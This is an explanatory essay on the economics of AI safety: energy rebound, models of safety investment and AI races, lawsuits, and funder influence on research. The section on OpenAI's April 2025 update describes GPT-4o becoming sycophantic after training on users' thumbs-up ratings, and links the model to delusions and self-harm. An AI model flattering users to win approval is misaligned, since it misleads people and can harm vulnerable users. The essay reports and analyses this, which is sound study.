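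Suppose a chatbot uses 10 units of energy to answer a question, and engineers cut this to 5. If people ask as many questions as before, total energy use halves. But answers are now cheaper, and if people ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by 50%. A company that kept its output the same would save some money, but rivals who expanded would take its customers. O'Neill and colleagues therefore expect growth in use to outweigh the energy savings.

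Efficiency gains don't always lead to a rebound in resource use. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that the world's data centres had increased their computing work more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018 while using only about 6% more energy. The AI boom looks more like a rebound, or at least like demand growing faster than efficiency. Google's data centres consumed 16 billion litres of water in 2021 and 28 billion in 2023, according to *Limits to AI Growth*.

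O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on the energy that data centres use, so that gains in efficiency could lead to more answers but not to higher total energy use. They would also tax environmental damage and turn the leading labs into non-profits under collective ownership. More broadly, they want "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising any one of them. A cap in one country might push data centres into another, as Crawford warns about regulation in general.

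They also argue that a growth economy makes AI more dangerous, because we would be training it to pursue exponential growth. This is the weakest part of their case. Labs train models to predict text and complete tasks, and a model built in a growth economy doesn't automatically learn to pursue growth. Their point about speed is stronger. A lab that finds a cheaper way to train models could spend the savings on more testing, but competition pushes it to train a bigger model instead.

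Ending the profit motive wouldn't necessarily end the race. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it raced to build nuclear and biological weapons, and an anthrax leak from one of its military laboratories killed dozens of people in 1979. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that the Soviet Union was also obsessed with growth, which may be true, but then there are very few powerful countries on which to test their theory.

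The case for growth is that it pays for safety and welfare. Someone who earns $2,000 a year may reasonably accept a dangerous job for another $500, while someone who earns $100,000 would refuse. The economist Charles Jones showed in *Life and Growth* (2016) that a society can likewise spend a larger share of its income on safety as it gets richer. Growth also caused most of the fall in extreme poverty, from more than 2 billion people in 1990 to about 800 million. Post-growth writers want only rich countries to stop pursuing growth, but poor countries depend on selling to rich ones.

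Some AI supporters go further and would scale AI now, then use it to repair the damage later. Hao doubts that general-purpose AI can do this, and thinks we may not have the resources to waste on trying. She would rather fund specialised tools for medicine and climate change. Repairing the damage later works for some problems, as when rich countries cleaned up many of the rivers they had polluted, but it can't work for a disaster that kills everyone.

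### What "extraction" adds to "externality"

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. The fumes in Memphis are a textbook example, and economists can object to them without using the word "extraction". Their usual remedy would be to charge xAI for the harm.

Low pay differs from an externality because the data worker is part of the transaction and her wage is the price. An economist who looks only for externalities would find nothing wrong with it. Crawford and Hao ask how workers and companies split the gain, and why the workers had so little bargaining power.

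The idea of an externality also assumes that we know who owns what. Whether AI companies took something from authors by training on their books depends on whether authors own the right to license that use. Hao's first parallel is about who gets to settle such questions, and the Justice Department's support for OpenAI is the kind of influence that worries her.

Critics often neglect the benefits to people outside the industry. The AI Now Institute warns that AI companies will "capture the lion's share of the value", which would be unusual. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI companies may keep much more if a few of them come to dominate, but users already get a lot of value from free and cheap services.

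A student's free chatbot doesn't compensate Okinyi for losing his family, though, and adding up the benefits hides that. But critics can also use "extraction" to condemn any profitable trade with someone poorer. A critic who calls a job extractive should be able to say what wage and conditions would make it fair.

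## When does profit pay for safety, and when does it not?

An AI company that makes its product safer often helps people who will never pay it. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million, retains customers who would otherwise take $6 million of business elsewhere, and prevents $20 million of harm to outsiders. The company loses $4 million, but society gains $16 million (6 + 20 − 10). The harm to outsiders is an externality, so a company that cares only about profit ignores it.

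Now suppose the courts make the company pay for half of the outside harm. The safeguard then also saves it $10 million in damages, so the company gains $6 million by adopting it. Any share above a fifth would make the safeguard profitable.

If the customers it kept would otherwise have moved to an equally good rival, the company's $6 million gain is the rival's loss, and society gains only $10 million. The company wants the safeguard just as much either way. Competition for customers can therefore make companies spend more on safety than they would if they acted together.

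### One model provider and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of one company that provides an AI and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms might be travel agencies that use the AI as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, but the provider pays nothing directly. Spending on safety means collecting data to train the AI to avoid such mistakes.

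The companies act in this order, and each anticipates what the others will do later:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee for using the AI.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and consumer demand sets the prices.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

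c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, *b* is how expensive accidents are, and *β* is how quickly more data prevents them. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. If *ρ* is ½, 100 units of the provider's data are worth 10 of the agency's.

Each firm keeps adding data until another unit would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target, *K*, for the total:

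K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), and k = K − n^ρ (or zero, if the provider has already reached the target)

*λ* is the price of a unit of data, and *A* is how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise. Suppose the target is 10 and the provider's data is worth 4, so the firm adds 6. If the provider's data becomes worth 8, the firm adds only 2, and the chatbot is no safer.

Competition raises the target because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. With ten firms selling fairly similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), *A* is four times as large as it would be if the firms maximised their joint profit. If *β* is 1, their safety target is then twice the level that would be best for the industry's profits, and slightly above the level that would be best if consumers' gains from the products counted too. Neither of those levels takes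 into account the harm that accidents do to customers. But each additional firm also shrinks every firm's sales, which gives each of them less reason to invest in safety.

The provider has a different problem. When the firms also collect data, and each pays a fixed fee on top of the cost of running the AI, the provider collects

n = (mφρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

where *m* is the number of firms, *λₚ* is the provider's price for a unit of data, and *φ* is its bargaining power, meaning the share of the gains it can claim through fees. The amount that would be best for the industry is the same formula without *φ*.

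With ten firms, *φ* and *ρ* both equal to ½, and data costing $1 per unit, the provider collects 6.25 units, but 25 would be best. The extra 18.75 units would let each firm collect 2.5 fewer, saving the ten of them $25. The provider would recover only half of that, $12.50, in higher fees, so it doesn't spend the $18.75. The firms would be better off sharing the cost of the extra data, but they bargain separately.

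In this example, the provider underinvests in safety, but the chatbots are just as safe because the firms make up the difference at greater expense. Underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe only when the firms rely completely on the provider. Tsoy also found that the provider invests less if it charges by usage, which is how Anthropic earns most of its revenue.

### What rules change in the model

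A regulator could require the finished chatbots to meet a minimum standard, but this changes what the firms do only if the standard is higher than their own target. They then collect more data, though a very strict standard could make them give up on AI.

Auditing the provider may improve safety less than expected. In the example, a rule requiring the provider to collect 25 units of data would save the industry money but make the chatbots no safer, because the firms would collect less data themselves. Only a rule requiring more than 100 units would make the chatbots safer.

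Larger fines for accidents raise *b*, which makes safety data more valuable but reduces profits. Subsidies avoid that loss at the taxpayer's expense. Moving part of an existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect in the model, because the provider adds the cost to its fees.

These results depend on perfect enforcement and on AI not letting one firm drive the others out of business. Tsoy also left out catastrophic risks. The model is therefore best suited to ordinary mistakes that embarrass a paying business.

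### When safety slows a company down

In Tsoy's model, a safer firm wins customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) assumes the opposite. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and safety precautions only slow a team down.

Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

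How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each team chooses s = μ/(eN), where *N* is the number of teams. Cutting safety matters only if a team wins, and with more rivals it wins less often, so it has less to lose from cutting.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(eN − e + 1). Weak teams take the most risk.
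- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions.

Safety can't go above 1 in any of these cases. With *μ* set to 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
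| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the true values of *μ* and *e*. More rivals and more knowledge usually make the race more dangerous. But extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to beat many rivals.

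The industry resembles this model in some ways. It has only a few frontier labs, and they watch each other closely. In December 2025 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that its next reasoning model beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). Labs can study each other's released models but know less about unreleased ones, so their knowledge falls between the second and third cases. Enmity is probably below 1, since the four chief executives who backed a slowdown in September presumably prefer a rival's success to a disaster.

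The assumption that safety work delays a launch fits testing better than training. Teaching an AI system to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell, but a month of testing delays the launch by a month. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleges that the company tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months so that it could launch a day before a Google release. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports a further allegation that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If the allegations are true, OpenAI behaved much as the model predicts a team with a small lead would.

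The winner-takes-all assumption fits worst, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have many customers. It would fit better if AI began improving itself so quickly that the leader could pull away, as Anthropic suggests in its prospectus. Armstrong and colleagues also left out customers and courts, which can punish a company for a bad product long before any final disaster.

### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

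OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a good test of how well customers can do this. The update made GPT-4o, the default model, very sycophantic, meaning the model told people what they wanted to hear.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

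The fullest account of what happened inside the company is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and, according to four employees, were also more likely to come back to it daily.

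OpenAI also has staff talk to each new model and judge how it feels, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people too much. Three employees told the Times that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which testers said the model felt "slightly off" but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts may differ because the concerns about flattery never reached the formal review.

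OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, although Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's managers had to choose between good numbers and a few colleagues' unease, and they went with the numbers. The company later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained, and some mocked the model by asking it for praise. When one asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

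However, the version OpenAI restored after a few days was sycophantic too, as Altman admitted, though its flattery was subtler. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it kept it as the default for months, until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

### What later reporting added about growth

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Later reporting suggests that this wasn't a one-off mistake. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, Wall Street Journal, 2025) found that training on users' reactions had significantly increased the number of daily ChatGPT users. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this training showed little improvement in science or reasoning. The article also reports that engineers kept using it in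 later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

The pressure for growth continued after the failure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal linked to his message was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. He thought OpenAI had fixed the worst effects of training on those signals.

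OpenAI argues that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is surely true of most of them, but the number of people who return doesn't show whether they find it useful or are lonely and can't stop using it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that this is only a correlation, and lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

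A trial that measures what most users like can also miss serious harm to a few. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, some of whom would have been ill anyway, and their distress would hardly affect the average.

It is unclear whether profit was the reason OpenAI shipped HH. A university lab that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks would probably get flattery too. But OpenAI did come to care more about usage. When it began measuring usage closely in early 2023, Turley recalled, colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product. The company then hired thousands of people, many from technology giants that try to keep users on their screens. The change in OpenAI's priorities looks like a selection effect from this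 hiring, reinforced by investors' demand for growth.

OpenAI accepted some commercial cost to fix the problem. GPT-5 was less flattering, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognising mental health problems. Many users hated it and complained so much that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. One of them, Brandon Estrella, told the Journal in a story carried by To Vima that the model had talked him out of suicide. Doctors have also linked the model to psychotic delusions.

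### Customers who want reliability

A business that uses AI to serve its own customers has a much stronger reason to care about mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said, and ordered it to pay him about C$800. The sum is trivial, but an airline that expects thousands of such claims would pay more for a chatbot that gets the rules right.

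Business customers can also test a product properly before buying it. A software company can check whether an AI's code runs and switch to another supplier if the code keeps breaking.

In 2026 OpenAI planned to shift its focus towards businesses and coding tools after seeing Anthropic succeed with them, according to CTech's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*. Selling to businesses gives OpenAI more reason to make its models reliable. But Anthropic's customers may have chosen it because they preferred the way Claude writes code, rather than for its safety. There seem to be no good public figures on how much extra businesses pay for reliability.

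A business's incentives also depend on what it sells. Replika, an app that lets people create AI companions, was one of OpenAI's early business customers. Many of its users fell in love with their companions, and some said they relied on them to manage suicidal thoughts. A company like that profits from its users' attachment. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought supplying Replika was risky, and told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. By late 2025 it was planning to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT itself.

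Even a careful business customer pays mainly for protection against its own losses. A bank wants a chatbot that doesn't misstate interest rates, but it has little reason to pay extra so that the same AI refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

### Making companies pay afterwards

Lawsuits can make a company care about harms that don't drive customers away. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to keep people talking.

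In May 2024, according to TIME, OpenAI stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. It instead told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" and not to encourage self-harm. There could be a good reason for this, since counsellors also keep talking to suicidal people. The family's lawyer calls the change an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", and will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the HH update, so it can't have contributed to his death.

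On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety. They want penalties, damages and the profits it made from young users who were harmed, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court has established their claims, and OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Such cases can be expensive. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*.

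Some of OpenAI's safety improvements came before the lawsuits. The company released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued. It added parental controls in September, after the suit, which may have hurried them along. The plaintiffs' lawyers also take credit for GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI officials said internally that they had found the model's harmful effects hard to contain, but by then retiring it cost the company very little.

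Liability gives companies less reason to adopt safeguards when harm is hard to prove. Suppose a court in the opening example would make the company pay for all the outside harm, but victims can prove their case only one time in ten. The company then expects to pay $2 million, and still loses $2 million by adopting the safeguard. If victims must also prove that the company knew about the danger, the company has a reason not to look for it. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm in early 2025, though it later published its own estimates of users in distress while the Raines were suing it.

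### Which harms the market notices

Companies have the strongest financial incentive to prevent harm that customers suffer themselves, notice quickly and can trace to the product, such as broken code or flattery so crude that people laugh at it. The incentive is weaker when the harm is slow and feels pleasant at the time. Many people who used GPT-4o for hours a day wanted more of it, and some of them may have been right that it was good for them.

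Harm to outsiders hardly affects a company's sales. The victim of an AI-assisted scam, for example, usually has no subscription to cancel. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, provides good evidence of this from companies that British financial regulators had punished. The companies' market value fell by almost nine times the fines on average, but their reputations suffered only when the misconduct hurt customers or investors. Share prices didn't fall when it hurt other people. AI companies may differ, because their staff and regulators also care about outsiders.

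Labs spend money on preventing catastrophes, even though few customers ask them to. They may do it out of conviction, to attract researchers who care about safety, or to avoid regulation. It is unclear whether safety work that helps sell products crowds out work on preventing catastrophes.

Liability is a weak incentive against the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. At the regulators' figure of $13 million per death, an accident that killed a million people would do $13 trillion of damage. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in mid-2026. Even if a court took all of it, the company would pay for only about 6.5% of the harm, less than the 20% needed to make the safeguard worthwhile in the opening example.

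## How do funders shape research outside the companies?

University researchers and charities can study harms that AI companies have little commercial reason to look for. But they need salaries, computers and data, and much of this comes from technology companies or a few rich donors. By choosing which work to support, a funder can change what a whole field studies without asking anyone to change a result.

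### How to shift a field without cheating

Selective funding means supporting researchers whose topics or methods already suit the funder. Suppose 100 academics study the harms of social media. Fifty study how users behave, such as who shares false stories, and fifty study how the platforms' design affects people. Each publishes two papers a year. A social media company then gives grants to 25 of the academics who study users, and they hire assistants and publish four papers a year each. The academics who study users now publish 150 papers a year (25 × 4 + 25 × 2), while those who study design still publish 100.

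If universities hire the next generation of academics in proportion to the papers published on each topic, 60 of the next 100 will study users. If the company keeps funding half of the academics who study users, that number will rise to 69 in the following generation and 77 in the one after. This shift doesn't require anyone to lie, change their mind or publish an incorrect paper.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection", a term from the philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner. It also describes "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for good research on some other cause of the harm. Coca-Cola funded studies of obesity and lack of exercise, and the tobacco industry promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Lack of exercise and asbestos do harm people, so a reviewer might have found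 nothing wrong with any single study.

Technology companies have an extra advantage because they control access to their products. Anyone can buy a can of cola and test it, but an academic who wants to run an experiment on Facebook's feed needs Meta's permission. Academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 American election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant by the usual test, but not after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used looser standards when it studied its platform's benefits. The problem is those looser standards. The adjustment was good practice, because anyone who tests enough outcomes will find something by luck.

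### Company money at AI conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are probably underestimates, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and companies also provide free computing. The data end just as the ChatGPT boom was beginning.

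| Who paid | Papers | Median citations | Average age of the work they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public bodies and non-profits | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| Nobody named | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

Their most striking claim is that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. This comparison is unfair to the larger groups because it divides a version of the h-index by the number of papers in each group. The index is the largest number *h* for which a group has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Companies funded 570 papers with at least 570 citations each, or 12% of their 4,801 papers. Public bodies and non-profits funded 893 papers with at least 893 citations each, a much higher threshold, but that is only 4% of their 25,190 papers. Median citation counts don't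 have this problem, and the median for company-funded papers is still about twice that for papers with public or non-profit funding.

The evidence that company funding has created an insular body of research is weak. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but the gap was even larger for the other two groups. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but on average it was only about seven weeks newer than the work cited by publicly funded papers.

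Funding seems to explain very little of why some papers get more citations than others. Gnewuch and Ruas found a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that funding accounts for, which is about 1.8%. They took the correlation itself as that share and reported 13.3%.

### Who studies the platforms?

Social media is a better place to look for influence, because the companies would obviously prefer some research questions to others. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, or collaborated with their staff.

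They found such a tie in 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers mentioned one. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules seemed to require them to disclose.

Half the papers had at least one author with an industry tie, but only 21% of the authors had one, which falls short of an industry takeover. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have a 51% chance of including at least one such author (1 − 0.79³). A tie could also be as slight as having written a paper with a Microsoft employee four years earlier.

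But a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie to the companies, and so did 34% of the academics who edited the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with such a tie. The estimate for reviewers is shaky because it extrapolates from 82 who agreed to be named.

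Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The papers on platforms got about twice as many citations each, so other academics were evidently interested in the topic. This pattern is what we would expect if companies paid to study users and avoided studying their own products. However, researchers often need a company's help to run experiments on its users, while they can study the structure of a network with public data or mathematics, so some of the ties may come from the methods rather than the companies' preferences.

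### Academics who leave

Companies also influence universities by hiring their graduates and researchers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading research institutions move to industry. The second figure is lower partly because it includes established professors, who have more reason to stay.

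The labs' hiring also affects students who are still at university. If Jasmine Sun's friend at Berkeley was right that half of a cohort chose dissertation topics to please AI labs, the labs were influencing research they had never paid for. The studies of acknowledgements and past collaborations can't detect this, so company influence on universities may be larger than they suggest, though nobody has measured it.

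Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, think universities can't compete with companies at the frontier and shouldn't try. They would rather have academics judge the quality of research, check whether results can be reproduced, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This work would be valuable, but young academics usually get permanent jobs by publishing something new rather than checking other people's work.

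### Did the money change anyone?

As with a lab's staff, companies may have chosen researchers who already worked on a topic, their money may have changed what researchers worked on, or it may have made no difference. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these happened, or whether companies are drawn to researchers who are already famous or help make them famous.

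Evidence from medicine suggests that established scientists are hard to redirect. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how American biomedical researchers responded when the government offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly from their usual topic. If AI researchers are similar, companies mostly choose people who already work on the topics they want and rarely get others to switch. Students are probably easier to redirect, because they have no established topic to give up.

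A better test would compare people who narrowly won a company's fellowship with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be alike at the start, so if the winners moved more towards the topics the company favours, the money would be the likely cause. The companies have the lists of applicants and could publish the results.

A company can shift a field without changing anyone's mind, just by choosing which researchers to fund, as in the example of the 100 academics. If companies mainly pick researchers whose views already suit them, public funders can restore the balance by supporting the others. If company money changes the people who take it, journals and regulators should also be more careful about relying on those researchers.

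### A small field with few donors

AI safety research outside the labs depends much less on company grants. It developed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and for years hardly anyone outside the movement would fund it.

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, about 600 of them on technical research. Anthropic alone now employs almost five times as many people. The field's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient spent more than $205 million on preparing for advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The article criticizes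 Coefficient, and the criticism is more credible because Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

A dataset compiled in 2026 covers 323 events in the field's history since 2005, including 79 grants worth $764 million. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, provided 77% of the philanthropic money. The two main donors to independent safety research have also both invested in a frontier lab. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part in it.

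In the dataset, money and researchers' attention rarely seem to move together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received only about $1 million in recorded grants, but researchers posted 657 papers on it in 2025, up from 69 in 2021. For each recorded grant dollar, it got about 37 times as much attention as the field's average. Research on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, had no recorded grants of its own before 2024 and then received almost $97 million, nearly all of it within two years.

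These mismatches are weaker evidence than they look. The dataset measures attention through keyword searches of papers, and many large grants went to organisations with no topic specified. The labs also employ many interpretability researchers, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that works on interpretability. The grant figure for interpretability is probably low because labs and investors were paying for the work.

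Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. He may be right about the cause, but students could also find the subject fascinating. Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025, which created a natural experiment. If students follow the jobs, universities should start producing fewer interpretability papers within a few years.

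Money also works through a community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). A summary from Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists the four places where they looked:

- Web forums and career advice bring people into the field and tell them which jobs matter.
- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give them a reason to hurry.
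- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions pay newcomers to work on those problems.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. Their argument explains how people come to share a belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is wrong. Climate scientists also train one another's students and review one another's papers, and that doesn't make their conclusions wrong. Prizes can also reward disagreement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on the risks of AI.

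### One career, the same few people

Suppose a computer science student reads about AI risk on a forum and wins a place on MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers. Her mentor suggests a topic and later recommends her for a grant. The grantmaker knows the mentor and has already paid for the programme. She uses the grant to write a paper, which the community discusses on LessWrong, the forum where many of its members publish first. A non-profit with the same donor then offers her a job.

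A junior researcher who loses interest in her mentor's topic halfway through risks a lot by saying so, even if nobody ever tells her what to think. The people who could give her a reference, a grant or a job may all know each other, and some of them share houses. Alex Altair, who recruited for a small research group, told Transformer it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

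Winning a grant early in a career makes later funding more likely. In 2018, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt showed that young scientists who scored just above the cut-off for a Dutch grant received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those who scored just below it. The two groups were almost equally good, but those who missed out applied for fewer grants afterwards. An early rejection could do even more damage in a field with few funders.

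The number of independent funders matters as much as the amount of money. Suppose an unusual idea has a 20% chance of appealing to any one funder. If ten funders decide separately, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With two funders, the chance is 36%. If all ten rely on the same adviser, the chance falls to 20%, regardless of how much money they have.

Researchers can also lose funding when a donor fails. The FTX Future Fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety in 2022, but its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed in a fraud that November. Some recipients had to return money they had planned to live on.

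### The questions nobody pays for

Sociologists such as David Hess use the term "undone science" for research that people outside a field want but that never starts because nobody funds it, even if nobody tries to suppress it.

Research with human participants is a good candidate for funding. Many of the harms people fear from AI happen to its users, who may become dependent on it or be deceived by it. Yet safety researchers mostly test models on fixed sets of questions or use an AI to simulate a person. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them to find out why. In every discipline the study compared, respondents thought research with participants should be used more than they currently used it.

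Researchers rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal):

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Trouble finding participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on their career | 0.93 |

One researcher lost a major grant and had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study of people using AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000, so the same budget could have paid for 300 such papers. The comparison is extreme because neuroscience is expensive. Paying 500 people $5 each to take part in an online experiment costs only $2,500, though someone still has to design the experiment, get it through an ethics review and screen out fake participants.

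The low rating for careers is some evidence against the idea that incentives explain the gap. Career worries may not matter much here, but people could also be reporting them as a lack of time. A student who needs three papers to get a job can't spend a year recruiting hospital patients, and she may well say she is too busy.

Some interviews support that reading. One doctoral student's adviser wanted only to improve scores on standard tests and build general AI, so the student planned to slip in other topics while making the thesis look conventional. A theorist avoided studies with participants because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as women's work.

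Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and about 70% of their respondents were academics, so the survey is weaker evidence about non-profits and labs. Some respondents thought existing trials with participants were badly designed. More money would not fix the design unless it paid for people who know how to run trials.

Checking other people's results may be another neglected task. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. But a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. A better test would be to count how many papers from a few years ago other teams have tried to reproduce.

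### Is a close community so bad?

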